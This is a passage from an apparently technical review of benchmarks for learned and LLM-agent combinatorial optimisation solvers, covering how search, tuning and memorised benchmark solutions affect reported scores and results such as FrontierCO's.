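SoftTabu, which replaces ECO-DQN's network with linear regression, performed better than ECO-DQN on seven of the 16 types and worse on four, by at most 0.4 points. Nath and Kuhnle slightly overstate this result in their abstract, where they write that the replacement leaves performance the same or better.

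In the 2023 experiments, ECO-DQN beat tabu search on four of the six groups of GSET graphs. One difference from MaxCut-Bench is that these experiments allowed less search. Each solver had five random starts with four steps per vertex, or 20 steps per vertex in total, whereas in MaxCut-Bench each had 50 starts with two steps per vertex, or 100 in total. ECO-DQN may therefore have an advantage in short searches that disappears in longer ones.

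Only one learned solver, ANYCSP, consistently beat tabu search. It treats maximum cut as a set of constraints, one per edge, that require the edge's two ends to be in different groups. Its network can change any number of vertices in one step, so it does not depend on a classical rule for choosing single flips. Its lead is therefore harder to attribute to a classical search method, but ANYCSP also takes more computation to run than tabu search.

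A comparison can be unfair even when every method gets the same number of steps. S2V-DQN and forward greedy give the same answer every time they run on a graph, so Nath and Kuhnle ran them once per graph and the other methods 50 times. The comparison between S2V-DQN and forward greedy is fair in this respect, but when reversible greedy beats S2V-DQN, part of its lead may come from keeping the best of 50 attempts.

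### A grid of networks and searches for tours

*Unify ML4TSP* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ML4TSPBench, which splits solvers for the travelling salesman problem into parts and recombines them. The network may score edges, generate whole tours by diffusion, choose the next city, or predict an edge's regret, which is how much longer the best tour would be if it had to include that edge. One search procedure builds a complete tour from the network's output, and another may improve it. The network's training method is a separate choice.

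Fu and colleagues' Monte Carlo tree search builds its own starting tours, but in ML4TSPBench the improvement part of the search can start from any tour, including a greedy or random one.

The table shows the optimality gaps for four networks, each run with four decoders, on the 128 test instances with 500 cities. The normalised network is the edge-scoring network with an added step that makes the edge scores at each city sum to two, because a tour uses exactly two edges at every city. The diffusion network is a modified DIFUSCO.

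| Decoder | Edge scores | Normalised edge scores | Diffusion | DIMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 12.24% | 8.50% | 6.70% | 18.49% |
| Greedy, then 2-opt | 2.09% | 1.33% | 0.88% | 3.74% |
| Greedy, then tree search | 0.84% | 0.58% | 0.86% | 4.88% |
| 50 random tours, then tree search | 0.30% | 0.14% | 0.44% | 6.70% |

The first network's gap shrinks by a factor of about 40 from the top row to the bottom, with no change to the network. Diffusion is best under greedy decoding and 2-opt but falls behind both edge-scoring networks when the tree search starts from random tours, so a paper that tested only one decoder could have reported either ranking.

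Normalisation, by contrast, improves the edge-scoring network in every row, so the improvement probably lies in the network's output and does not depend on one particular search. Normalisation does not help on 100 cities when the tree search starts from 50 random tours, because the search leaves almost nothing to improve at that size. The gaps there are 0.002% with normalisation and 0.001% without it.

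More search does not always help. Beam search keeps many partial tours at once and returns the complete tour to which the network gives the highest probability, which need not be a short one. On 500 cities, beam search with 1,280 partial tours took about 100 times as long as greedy decoding, and the first network's gap rose from 12.24% to 23.63%. DIMES did worse with the tree search than with 2-opt, perhaps because its scores, which 2-opt ignores, steered the search towards poor edges.

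On 500 cities, the best combination had a gap of 0.14% and took 55 seconds per instance. LKH-3 reached 0.07% in about four seconds.

The grid compares networks well, but its main results include no row in which the same searches run without a network, so they can't show how much of the 0.14% the tree search would have achieved alone. Li, Ma and colleagues separately tested trivial heatmaps, in which the scores were all one, random, or based on distance. The learned heatmap did best, which they took as confirmation that learning has a significant role in the tree search. They plot the result without giving gap figures, and they don't mention tuning the search separately for each heatmap. Pan and colleagues found that such tuning brought a heatmap of zeros to within about a percentage point of the best networks, so the plot can't establish how much the network contributes.

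### Greedy decoding across seven problems

*ML4CO-Bench-101*, a NeurIPS benchmark by Ma, Pan and colleagues from the same research group, applies the approach more widely. It covers seven graph problems, with 24 training datasets and 65 test datasets, and classifies solvers by how they produce a solution, the type of network, and how the network learns. The benchmark's page describes three unified solvers that combine features of earlier ones.

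Ma and colleagues run their experiments in two stages. They first give every network the simplest greedy decoder and no post-processing, so that differences in scores come mainly from the networks. They then vary the decoders and post-processing, and compare the best learned solvers with traditional ones. Readers can therefore check whether a solver that does well in the second stage also did well in the first.

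Li, Ma and colleagues' results for independent sets show why the greedy stage is worth reporting. On the SATLIB graphs, a supervised network with greedy decoding found sets averaging 421.7 vertices in 0.02 seconds, and a diffusion network found 424.5 in about a second. KaMIS found 426.0 in ten seconds. The classical greedy method in the 2018 tests averaged about 404, though on different SATLIB graphs. Networks can therefore learn a good deal about these graphs, even though random numbers did as well as a trained network's output in a tree search with reduction and local search.

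### Unfamiliar instances

A solver may do well with a minimal decoder only because the test instances resemble the training instances. Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026) address this in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, a review of 344 methods for tours and vehicle routes. Their new evaluation pipeline centres on zero-shot in-problem generalisation, which means solving unfamiliar instances of the same problem without further training. They ran representative solvers under both this pipeline and the conventional one.

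Under the new pipeline, many of the neural solvers did worse than random insertion and nearest neighbour, which is a weak rule. Random insertion takes the cities in random order and inserts each one where it lengthens the tour least. Ba and colleagues concluded that the conventional pipeline tends to give results that are too optimistic.

Some networks do worse than an insertion rule even on instances like those they were trained on. In ML4TSPBench, a simple insertion method had a gap of 7.7% on 50 cities, while the unsupervised UTSP had 12.6% with greedy decoding and DIMES had 11.8%. Networks that choose one city at a time did much better, with gaps of 1.0% for AM and 0.2% for POMO. Including insertion in the main comparison would have made it obvious that UTSP and DIMES were weak.

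A strong search can hide poor generalisation as well as a poor network. When Li, Ma and colleagues tested networks trained on 500 cities on instances with 1,000, the normalised network followed by tree search had a gap of only 0.80%. They suggest that strong search reduces the damage from worse predictions. Nath and Kuhnle's maximum cut experiments provide a clearer case. They trained solvers on 40-vertex graphs with hubs and tested them on similar graphs with 500 vertices. S2V-DQN, which can't reverse its choices, reached only 50% of the best-known cut. ECO-DQN reached 99%, but SoftTabu also reached 99% and plain tabu search 97%, so ECO-DQN's score is weak evidence that its network generalises well.

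### The three results to report

These designs suggest a common rule that neither MaxCut-Bench nor ML4TSPBench fully follows. A paper on a learned solver should report results for the network with a minimal decoder, the full decoder with a trivial input in place of the network's output, and the network with the full decoder. All three should have the same time limit and equal tuning.

If G(x, d) is the gap when decoder d receives input x, the network's contribution under that decoder is

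G(trivial input, d) − G(network, d).

In Pan and colleagues' tuned tree search on 1,000 cities, for example, replacing the heatmap of zeros with DIFUSCO's heatmap reduced the gap from 1.16% to 0.53%. The network therefore removed 0.63 percentage points, a little over half of the gap. It would look useless if judged only by its greedy result, a gap of nearly 60%, and excellent if judged only by the combined result.

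The minimal decoder tests whether the network can guide a solver without much help. Its score can't predict how useful the same network will be to a strong search, as the changes in ranking in ML4TSPBench show. To interpret the score, a reader also needs the score of a simple rule that uses no network, such as insertion for tours or the degree-based rule for independent sets.

Running the full decoder with a trivial input shows how well the search performs without learning. The result depends on which trivial input is used. Random numbers or a uniform heatmap can severely weaken a search that relies on its input to rule out bad choices, which makes the network look better than it is. A distance formula or SoftTabu's linear score is a stricter test because it provides easily computed information that any designer would have. If the trained network beats only the random input, it may have learned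 nothing beyond that information.

The combined score measures the complete solver, but without the other two results it can't show where the performance comes from.

### Networks that help only with the right search

A network can look weak under greedy decoding because it was trained for a different purpose. In ML4TSPBench, the regret-predicting network had a gap of 15.6% on 100 cities with greedy decoding, compared with 7.1% for the edge-scoring network. The order reversed under guided local search, which repeatedly penalises an edge in the current tour and looks for changes that remove it. With one second of search, the regret network's gap was 1.0% and the edge-scoring network's was 3.3%.

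This happens because greedy decoding has to choose which edges to add, while guided local search has to choose which ones to remove. A regret score measures how much a bad edge worsens the solution, whereas an edge score mostly indicates that the edge is unlikely to belong in it. Judging networks only by greedy decoding would have rejected the one that guides local search better.

This still does not prove that the search needed a network. Classical guided local search uses edge length where this solver uses predicted regret, so edge length is the natural trivial input to compare against. ML4TSPBench's results do not include that comparison.

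In an extreme case, the network and the search could each fail alone but succeed together. Suppose a network picks out five edges at every city and the best tour uses only those edges, but the network gives all five the same score. Greedy decoding would choose among them arbitrarily and build a bad tour. A search that considered every edge might run out of time, but the same search could find an excellent tour if it were restricted to the five edges at each city.

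Fu and colleagues' ablation with a uniform heatmap seemed to show that the search needed a learned heatmap, but later tests found that a list of each city's nearest neighbours could provide most of the same benefit. A network can still be useful if it and the search each perform poorly alone, but showing that learning is necessary requires a comparison with a trivial input that supplies the same kind of information.

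### Time and tuning

The time limit has to include running the network. In ML4TSPBench, the diffusion network with greedy decoding and 2-opt took 1.6 seconds per 500-city instance and had a gap of 0.88%. The normalised edge-scoring network is much faster, so even with the tree search it took only 1.3 seconds, and its gap was 0.58%. Diffusion has the smaller gap if both networks use greedy decoding and 2-opt, but the edge-scoring network does if each solver can use any decoder that fits into about the same time. Both comparisons are useful, because the first measures the predictions under a particular decoder and the second measures the solver that someone would run.

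Tuning can matter as much as the network. Nath and Kuhnle (2023) report two scores for tabu search on the 2,000-vertex random graphs, 95.3% when compared with solvers trained on random graphs and 97.8% when compared with solvers trained on skew graphs. The most likely explanation is that the two comparisons used different tabu tenures. If so, changing that one setting would have removed most of ECO-DQN's lead over tabu search, since its best score on those graphs was 98.1%. Feng and colleagues also list removing human tuning bias as one of FrontierCO's benefits.

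Equal tuning means giving every combination, including the one without a network, the same practice instances and the same effort to find good settings. Leaving the classical search on its defaults favours the network, because training has already fitted the network to thousands of graphs like those in the test, while tabu search has only its tenure to adjust.

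## Memorised solutions: how they could raise scores and what has been shown

Replacing a network's output with noise can't reveal memorised solutions, so detecting them takes separate tests. Researchers have run very few such tests on optimisation problems. The main reason for concern is that a published solution could easily reach a solver.

### What the public libraries contain

Reinelt's *TSPLIB95*, the documentation of TSPLIB, lists each instance with its number of cities and the length of its shortest tour, or bounds where the optimum was still unknown. For berlin52, which has 52 cities, it gives an optimal length of 7542. For some instances, the library also includes a file with the shortest tour. Reinelt left out the other tours on purpose, writing in TSPLIB's *Questions and Answers* that it "should still be a challenge to find one".

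Other sources fill part of that gap. The Python package moptipyapps contains some TSPLIB instances with optimal tours, and a program can load a tour with one function call. The University of Waterloo publishes the points, a tour and a computation log for a collection of instances from chip design.

MIPLIB, the main public library of integer programs, gives the optimal values of 914 instances on its website. *Towards Foundation Models for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2024) describes a model that learned from 614 of these values and was tested on the other 300. This is a proper split, but a later benchmark that ran the same model on all of MIPLIB would test it partly on its own training data.

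### From a published solution to a score

Most neural solvers train on randomly generated instances, not on these libraries. Language models, however, train on a large sample of the public internet, which probably includes many of the libraries' pages, so a model given berlin52 might output a tour from memory.

An LLM agent such as Self-Refine produces a program that runs without the language model, so a memorised tour helps only if the model wrote it into the code. The program might check whether the instance has 52 cities and a certain first coordinate, and if so print a stored tour. It could also import a package that contains the tours, or download them if the test machine has internet access.

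An optimal value is less useful than a tour, because benchmarks normally recompute the cost from the solution, but it can still help as a target. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve, an agent that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, on 67 mathematical problems. One problem asks for the smallest set of points with a certain property in a finite geometry with q² points. AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. They then told it that a set leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, and it eventually found several. Ignoring constants, for q = 10,201 this increases the number of omitted points from about 94,000 to about a million.

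The hint contained only a size, not a construction. It may have worked by showing that the first results were far from the best. But mathematicians had already published a construction of that size, so the hint may also have helped the language model recall it.

According to *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), language models writing programs for one problem sometimes assumed that the optimum equalled a lower bound supplied with the instance. The programs searched only for a solution of exactly that value. Most instances had no such solution, so the programs wrongly reported them as infeasible. The same shortcut would have worked with a correct optimum recalled from a library.

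The last route is tuning on the test instances. A developer who tries 1,000 settings and keeps the one with the best test score learns at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, from the test set, which is far too little to store a tour. Tuning can still have a large effect on the score, and Pan and colleagues found much smaller gaps after tuning on TSPLIB itself.

A similar problem affects heuristics that language models write. EoH, which evolves heuristics with a language model, used five bin-packing instances to produce a rule that beat Best Fit, a classical rule that puts each item into the fullest bin with enough room. *LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection* (2025) reports that the evolved rule was almost level with Best Fit on 94,500 more varied instances. The rule may have fitted the original five instances by luck, or it may have a real advantage only on instances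 of that type. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the rule on more instances of the original type rather than on a varied set.

### How much a solver would have to store

Picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. An instance with 52 cities has 51!/2 different tours, so storing the best one takes

log₂(51!/2) ≈ 219 bits,

which fits into 28 bytes. As a plain list of city numbers, it is about 150 characters long. The same calculation gives the other tours in the table.

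| Solution | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Tour of 52 cities | 219 | 28 bytes |
| Tour of 1,000 cities | about 8,500 | 1.1 kilobytes |
| Tour of 85,900 cities | about 1.3 million | 160 kilobytes |
| Tour of 10 million cities | about 218 million | 27 megabytes |
| Independent set with one vertex from each of 100 groups of 40 | 532 | 67 bytes |

The last row describes a type of instance with a planted solution. Its 4,000 vertices form 100 groups of 40, and all vertices within a group are connected to each other, so an independent set can contain at most one vertex from each group. The planted set contains exactly one from each. There are 40^100 ways to choose such a set, so storing one takes about 532 bits (100 × log₂ 40), or 67 bytes. Such an instance can be very hard to solve, yet its solution is only a little longer than that of berlin52. If the generator is public, anyone who knows the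 random seed can recreate the planted set by running the generator again, without storing the solution.

Size therefore protects very large tours well against memorisation, but it gives almost no protection to independent sets of this kind. A language model could easily write the 67 bytes of such a set into a program. A tour of 10 million cities, written as a list of numbers, takes about 79 megabytes of text, which no current model could plausibly recite.

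A tour can be stored in less than 27 megabytes. A program that has the coordinates can store each next city by its rank among the current city's neighbours. Because the next city is usually one of the nearest few, an efficient code based on Pan and colleagues' counts needs a little over 2 bits per city, or roughly 3 megabytes for 10 million cities. A solver might also store only part of a good tour and leave the rest to local search. A program that can download the tour does not need to store it.

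### What researchers have measured

The available evidence is indirect. No published study appears to have tested whether language models can recite the best tours in TSPLIB, or to have compared an agent's scores on library instances with its scores on disguised copies.

An optimal result on a famous instance is weak evidence of memorisation. *MiLoop* (2026) describes a neural solver trained only on random 100-city instances. It found the optimal tour of berlin52 while building a single tour greedily, as did two earlier networks, BQ and LEHD. On eil51, another small TSPLIB instance, the MiLoop solver's greedy tour had a gap of 2.82%, but the best of its 100 attempts was optimal. A language model's program that solves berlin52 exactly may likewise have computed the tour rather than reproduced a memorised one.

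AlphaEvolve is a more suggestive case. On most of the 67 problems, it reached the best-known solution. One of them, the Kakeya problem in a finite geometry, is to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction was the same as a published one outside a three-dimensional part of the space, apart from trivial changes of variable, and fairly similar inside it. Georgiev and colleagues had not given AlphaEvolve the paper containing the published construction, and they present the result as a good example of discovery. But the paper may well have been in the language model's training data, and the match alone doesn't show whether AlphaEvolve rediscovered the construction or recalled it. AlphaEvolve also improved on the best-known solutions to several problems, and it can't have recalled these improved solutions because none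 as good were on record.

To check for memorised solutions, Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) plotted each model's scores on the 40 optimisation programming contests in *ALE-Bench* against the contest dates. If the models had relied on remembered solutions, their scores should have dropped for contests held after their training data ended, but no model showed a notable change at that point. One of the contest organisers also read the 12 best AI-written programs from the main experiment and found none that closely resembled a human entry. This is reasonable evidence that the models did not copy whole programs. It is weaker evidence against stored answers to particular instances, and a small drop in scores would be hard to see with only 40 contests.

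More recent agents have also improved solvers in ways that stored answers can't explain. In *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four coding agents work on tours, production scheduling and three industrial problems. On several of these problems, the agents' changes to existing solvers improved results on instances the agents had not seen. With EAX, a complex hand-written solver for tours, the gains were no larger than a simple parameter change could produce.

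Recall tests from other fields have given conflicting results. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested whether six language models could guess hidden parts of questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. On average, the test flagged 72.5% of the sampled questions as memorised, but that share may be too high because a model can sometimes infer the missing part from the rest of the question. Average accuracy in law and ethics fell by 20 percentage points when the questions were reworded indirectly.

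By contrast, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found no sign in *MLE-bench* that memorisation raised agents' scores in machine-learning competitions, even after rewriting the instructions to make each competition harder to recognise. *LLM-ACES* (2026) reports that a well-known benchmark for equation discovery, where a model has to find the formula behind a set of measurements, became significantly harder when generic labels replaced the names of systems and variables. The names may have triggered recall, but they also carry legitimate information about which formulas are plausible.

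The MMLU result shows that models can memorise public test material on a large scale. It is a poor guide to how often they memorise tours, because exam questions probably appear on many more websites, and a tour is a long list of numbers that the surrounding text does not explain.

### Disguising an instance without changing its solution

The most direct test of recall would be to give a model only the name "berlin52", with no coordinates or tools, and ask for the best tour. The model could not compute the tour without coordinates, and there are about 10^66 possible tours, so a single correct answer would be almost conclusive evidence of recall. A wrong answer would be weaker evidence against recall, because the model might remember the tour if given the coordinates.

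Another option is to disguise the instance. For most TSPLIB instances, the distance between two cities is

d = nint( √( (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ) ),

where nint rounds to the nearest whole number. Several changes leave every one of these distances exactly as it was:

- Renumbering the cities changes only their labels.
- Shifting the map by a whole number in either direction leaves the differences between coordinates the same.
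- Reflecting the map left to right or top to bottom changes only the signs of differences, which disappear when squared.
- A quarter turn swaps the horizontal and vertical differences, so the sum of their squares stays the same.

The best tour therefore remains the best and keeps the same length. A tester can combine these changes and also rename the instance.

Other rotations are riskier. They also preserve distances in exact arithmetic, but the new coordinates usually have endless decimals, which have to be cut off in a file. Two cities at (0, 0) and (1.5, 2) are exactly 2.5 apart, which TSPLIB rounds up to 3. After a 45-degree rotation, the second city is at about (−0.35355, 2.47487). With five decimals, the distance is just under 2.5 and rounds down to 2. Enough such changes could make a different tour the shortest. Enlarging the map has a similar effect, because the distances then round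 differently. Under TSPLIB's rules, unrounded distances "would define different problem instances".

The four changes above also don't work for every instance. Some TSPLIB instances use latitude and longitude, where a quarter turn would put the cities in different places on the globe. Others give a table of distances with no coordinates for the solver to use, so only the numbering of the cities can change.

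Whether a disguise works depends on what the solver has stored. Renumbering the cities makes a stored list of city numbers useless, but a list of coordinates still works unless the coordinates are shifted. A list of neighbour ranks, with a way to recognise the starting city, could still work after all four changes. A stable score on disguised instances is therefore good evidence against simple recall, but it can't rule out every form of recall. Reading the program also helps, because a long list of constants is easy to spot.

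A drop in the score does not prove recall either, because the form of an instance can affect the score even when there is no solution to remember. Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) showed this in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* with newly generated instances. They wrote three versions of each instance, designed to be equally difficult: one in textbook terms, one as an everyday task and one with its rule inverted. To invert graph colouring, for example, they required different colours for vertices without an edge between them, and swapped edges and non-edges in the graph.

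When GPT-4o translated travelling salesman instances into code for Gurobi, it reached the optimum on 86.0% of the textbook versions but on an average of 48.9% of the everyday ones. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model working without code, solved all the textbook graph colouring instances but 38% of the inverted ones. The instances had at most nine cities or vertices. Both models are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording. The lower scores suggest that the models relied on familiarity with textbook problems, which is different from remembering the solution to an instance.

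A test for stored solutions therefore needs a control group of new instances similar to the public ones. The tester can renumber and shift both groups in the same way. If results worsen equally on both, the solver is merely sensitive to how an instance is represented. If they worsen only on the public instances, recall is the more likely explanation. Neural solvers need this control too, because reflecting an instance or rotating it by 90 degrees can change a network's output.

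Solvers can also be tested on new instances from the same generator, where stored solutions cannot help. In *The FrontierOR Challenge*, for example, Wang, Hajek and colleagues (2026) plan to score programs on generated instances that they never publish. The new instances have to be about as hard as the old ones, and they need reference solutions, which can take a lot of computation to find for large tours. Planted solutions avoid this computation because the generator supplies the optimum. But many library instances come from real places or circuit boards, and no generator can produce another from exactly the same source.

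### Training on one fixed set of locations

Even if every test instance is new, parts of it may have appeared in training. A delivery company, for example, visits many of the same customers each week in different combinations. *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers* (Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks can exploit this overlap.

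Each training instance was a random selection of 100 locations from a fixed, generated set of 200, 500 or 10,000, and the test instances were new selections from the same set. The comparison networks were trained on the general distribution, where every instance has entirely new locations. Each solver had 10 seconds per instance. Solvers that build solutions step by step used the rest of their time to run simulated annealing, so their scores partly reflect hand-written search.

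The table shows results for tours on sets of 10,000 locations. Each entry gives two gaps to LKH-3, the first for the network trained on the general distribution and the second for the network trained on the fixed set. SGBS adds further search and training at test time to POMO, and NeuOpt uses a network to choose k-opt moves. The rotation and explosion sets are distorted versions of random maps.

| Solver | Uniform | Rotation | Explosion | Clustered |
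|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 0.14% → 1.22% | 1.67% → 1.65% | 3.33% → 1.68% | 3.39% → 4.60% |
| SGBS | 0.05% → 0.93% | 0.49% → 0.29% | 1.47% → 0.76% | 1.33% → 2.52% |
| NeuOpt | 0.30% → 0.20% | 0.19% → 0.07% | 0.55% → 0.54% | 0.32% → 2.36% |

The fixed set helped in seven of these twelve comparisons and in six of another twelve on vehicle routing. It helped almost every time on the rotation and explosion sets and rarely on the others. Thyssens and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set narrows the gap to classical solvers, but the results support this only for some types of map.

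It is also unclear whether familiar locations caused the gains. Two selections of 100 from 10,000 locations share about one location on average, so the same pair of neighbours rarely recurs. With 200 locations, two selections share about 50, so familiarity should help much more. In the only direct comparison at that size, on vehicle routing, SGBS's gap fell from 9.46% to 1.84%, but POMO's rose from 0.45% to 1.35% and NeuOpt's from 2.93% to 10.03%. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain some of these differences.

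In a separate comparison with classical solvers, Thyssens and colleagues gave each solver 0.7, 5 or 50 seconds. LKH-3 found the better tours in every case but one, where a network was ahead by 0.01%. But on one vehicle-routing set, SGBS's routes were 4.2% shorter than those of HGS, the leading classical solver for that problem. This result needs checking, because HGS normally gets very close to the optimum on instances with 100 customers, and LKH-3's routes were within 0.22% of HGS's. If SGBS's lead is real, both classical solvers missed the optimum by about 4%. A difference in how the solvers calculated route length or enforced vehicle capacity seems at least as likely.

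None of the networks could have memorised the test solutions. There are about 10^59 ways to select 100 locations from 200, so a test instance would almost never have appeared in training. A network could, however, learn which locations tend to follow one another in good routes. This specialisation is useful for a company with regular customers, because future instances will come from the same locations. The test matches that use, since it draws new selections from the same set. It does not measure how the network would perform in another city, which would require a test on new locations.

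Storing a whole solution can be useful. A company that visits exactly the same customers every day should compute a good route once and reuse it. Memorising the best tour of a public benchmark instance such as berlin52 has no such use, because TSPLIB already provides that tour.

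## FrontierCO, a benchmark built on open and hard instances

FrontierCO is designed to prevent heuristic hacking through its choice of test instances. Feng and colleagues describe half of the instances as open or requiring heavy computation to solve, and reason that a hand-written decoder or a memorised solution is less useful on them. Learned solvers trail classical ones on nearly every problem, but the protection against heuristic hacking is much less consistent across problems. It is weakest for independent sets, where the size of the best set was public for every hard graph.

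### Eight problems with two test sets each

| Problem | What the solver looks for | Hard test set | Classical solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set | The largest set of vertices with no edge between any two | 16 graphs, 1,150 to 4,000 vertices | KaMIS |
| Dominating set | The smallest set of vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour in it | 20 graphs, 1.05 to 4.3 million vertices | Gurobi |
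| Travelling salesman | The shortest tour | 19 instances, 10,000 to 10 million cities | LKH-3 |
| Vehicle routing | The shortest routes for vehicles with limited capacity | 10 instances, 3,000 to 30,000 customers | HGS |
| Facility location | The cheapest sites to open, and the customers each one serves | 30 instances, 2,000 sites and 2,000 customers | Gurobi |
| p-median | A fixed number of sites with the smallest total distance to customers | 12 instances, 10,510 to 498,378 locations | GB21-MH |
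| Job-shop scheduling | The schedule that finishes all jobs soonest | 20 instances, up to 100 jobs and 60 machines | CPLEX |
| Steiner tree | The cheapest tree that connects certain vertices of a graph | 50 graphs, 64 to 4,096 vertices | SCIP-Jack |

Each problem also has an easy set of instances that were once difficult but that the best classical solvers now handle well, often with a gap below 1% after an hour. Every solver gets one CPU core and one hour per instance, and neural solvers also get a GPU. The score is the average primal gap, with each failure counted as 100%.

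Most reference solutions come from published papers and competition leaderboards. Where no good reference existed, as with dominating sets and facility location, Feng and colleagues ran Gurobi for up to two hours. Gurobi's score on those two problems mostly reflects the difference between a one-hour run and a run of up to two hours, so a gap near zero is not evidence that it came close to the optimum.

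The three LLM agents are Self-Refine; FunSearch, which evolves ten separate populations of programs; and ReEvo, which has the model write down why some programs did better than others. The agents never see the code that loads the instances and scores the solutions. The generated instances they practise on have 1,000 cities for tours and at most 500 customers for vehicle routing.

This arrangement stops an agent from tuning its program on the test instances, but it also prevents the agent from trying the program on full-size instances before the test. The practice instances for the hard p-median problems had 500 locations, while the test instances had up to 498,378. All three agents' programs failed on some of these test instances and averaged gaps above 70%.

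### Two versions of the claim

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Contemporary ML-Based Solvers for Combinatorial Optimization* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the FrontierCO paper, describes the hard set in its introduction as "free from any possible human heuristic hacking", but a later section describes the hard instances only as "less susceptible" to it. The version published at ICLR 2026 keeps only the weaker wording.

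The argument for the weaker claim is that many of the hard instances have no known optimum and existing heuristics can't solve them. If so, a decoder taken from a classical solver can't reach a perfect score, and there is no optimal solution to memorise. Difficulty does help with decoders in one respect, since a good network can improve the result on instances that the search can't solve alone.

The argument is weaker for memorisation, because FrontierCO scores each solution against the best-known one, whether or not that one is optimal. A program that printed the best-known solution to an open instance would get a gap of 0%.

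### Results

The table gives average primal gaps for the classical solver, the best neural solver and the best LLM agent on each set. Picking the best of several after the test makes the learned solvers look better than they should, because nobody could have known beforehand which one would perform best.

| Problem | Easy: classical | Easy: neural | Easy: agent | Hard: classical | Hard: neural | Hard: agent |
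|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set | 1.51% | 6.29% | 1.30% | 2.65% | 5.24% | 4.02% |
| Dominating set | 0.00% | 66.21% | 6.19% | 0.63% | 100.00% | 5.71% |
| Travelling salesman | 0.03% | 2.51% | 5.65% | 2.89% | 21.34% | 32.00% |
| Vehicle routing | 0.11% | 1.97% | 3.86% | 6.74% | 11.35% | 6.52% |
| Facility location | 0.00% | 3.22% | 7.31% | 0.01% | 55.35% | 7.41% |
| p-median | 0.53% | 42.91% | 2.84% | 0.32% | 100.00% | 70.64% |
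| Job-shop scheduling | 0.00% | 12.78% | 5.05% | 0.01% | 1.03% | 1.14% |
| Steiner tree | 0.00% | 14.00% | 8.29% | 0.50% | 13.10% | 5.82% |

The classical solver came first on 14 of the 16 sets, and an agent came first on the other two. No neural solver came first, though two came within about 1.5 percentage points of CPLEX on hard job-shop scheduling and took only about a minute per instance.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the size of the shortfall with LEHD, the network that builds tours one city at a time. Its published gap was 0.72% on a standard set of random instances, but on FrontierCO its gap was 10% on the easy tour instances and 77% on the hard ones. The change of formula can't explain the increase, because the primal gap makes long tours look better.

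The 77% mostly counts tours that LEHD never finished. The averages for another network, DIFUSCO, make this easiest to see. On the 19 hard instances it had a mean gap of 69.04% and a standard deviation of 45.57 points. Thirteen failures and six tours with gaps of about 2% would produce almost exactly these figures:

(13 × 100% + 6 × 1.96%) / 19 = 69.04%.

For LEHD, 13 failures would leave an average gap of about 27% on the other six instances. These counts are inferred from the averages, but the running times support them. LEHD took 4,767 seconds to build a single tour of 18,512 cities, longer than the hour allowed, and most of the hard instances probably have more cities. If the counts are right, DIFUSCO's tours were good whenever it produced one, and it failed on the other instances because they were too large.

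Many of the networks were also tested on instances unlike their training data. FrontierCO provides standard training data so that comparisons between neural solvers are fair, but Feng and colleagues ran most of the neural solvers with networks that their developers had trained and released. DIFUSCO's network was trained on random 10,000-city instances, and the network in SIL, the neural solver with the best tours, on 1,000-city ones. The results are a fair test of the networks as released, but they can't show how well the same designs would do after training on more varied instances.

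The independent-set results support the same conclusion. DiffUCO and SDDS, two diffusion-based solvers, were trained on graphs from the RB model, which also produced the hard test graphs, while the easy ones came from other sources. Both solvers did better on the hard graphs than on the easy ones, with gaps of 6.45% against 9.54% for DiffUCO and 5.24% against 11.85% for SDDS.

### The two sets on which an agent won

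The Self-Refine agent's program had an average gap of 1.30% on the 36 easy independent-set graphs, compared with 1.51% for KaMIS. That lead totals 7.6 percentage points across the graphs, about as much as missing one vertex adds to the gap on a single graph whose best set has 13. KaMIS took less than four minutes on a typical graph, while Self-Refine's program used the full hour.

KaMIS may be a poor baseline for these graphs. In the *Quantum Optimization Benchmarking Library* (2025), which includes some of them, KaMIS ran for more than an hour on the graph C4000.5 and found a set of 17 vertices, one fewer than the best set. Another solver without learning found a set of 18 in under two seconds on four graphics processors. If KaMIS also fell one vertex short on this graph in FrontierCO, that vertex accounts for almost three quarters of Self-Refine's lead.

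On the hard vehicle-routing instances, FunSearch's program had a gap of 6.52% and HGS had a gap of 6.74%. Both used the full hour, so this comparison is fairer, but it covers only ten instances, and each solver's gap varied by about 2.5 points between instances. HGS also did far worse at this size than on the easy set, where no instance has more than 483 customers and its gap was 0.11%. The reference solutions show that classical methods with more time can do much better than either program. According to CVRPLib (2022), the public library for these instances, three researchers improved five of the ten best-known solutions in April 2022 by using code from LKH-3 to merge earlier solutions.

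The other two agents did worse than FunSearch on the same ten instances, with gaps of 10.01% for ReEvo and 27.50% for Self-Refine. Feng and colleagues suggest that language models can combine known heuristics but can't reliably judge which combination will work, so each run may end with a different strategy of unpredictable quality. Across the 16 test sets, the three agents beat a classical solver in three of 48 comparisons (ReEvo also narrowly beat KaMIS on the easy graphs).

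### The algorithms the agents wrote

Self-Refine's program for independent sets first shrinks the graph with reduction rules. If the remaining graph is small, the program finds an optimal set with a known clique-finding algorithm. Otherwise it runs a local search like the one in KaMIS and keeps a pool of good sets. It then makes new sets by combining two from the pool, or by gradually changing one set into another and checking the sets in between. The agent narrowly beat KaMIS, but it had largely rebuilt that solver, which also combines reduction, local search and an evolving pool of solutions.

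FunSearch's program for vehicle routing is an iterated local search, which improves a solution until it gets stuck, disturbs it, and then improves it again. It places customers by regret insertion, which starts with the customer who would lose most by missing their best position. When one type of move stops helping, the program switches to another, a method called variable neighbourhood descent. Operations researchers had published all these techniques long before FunSearch.

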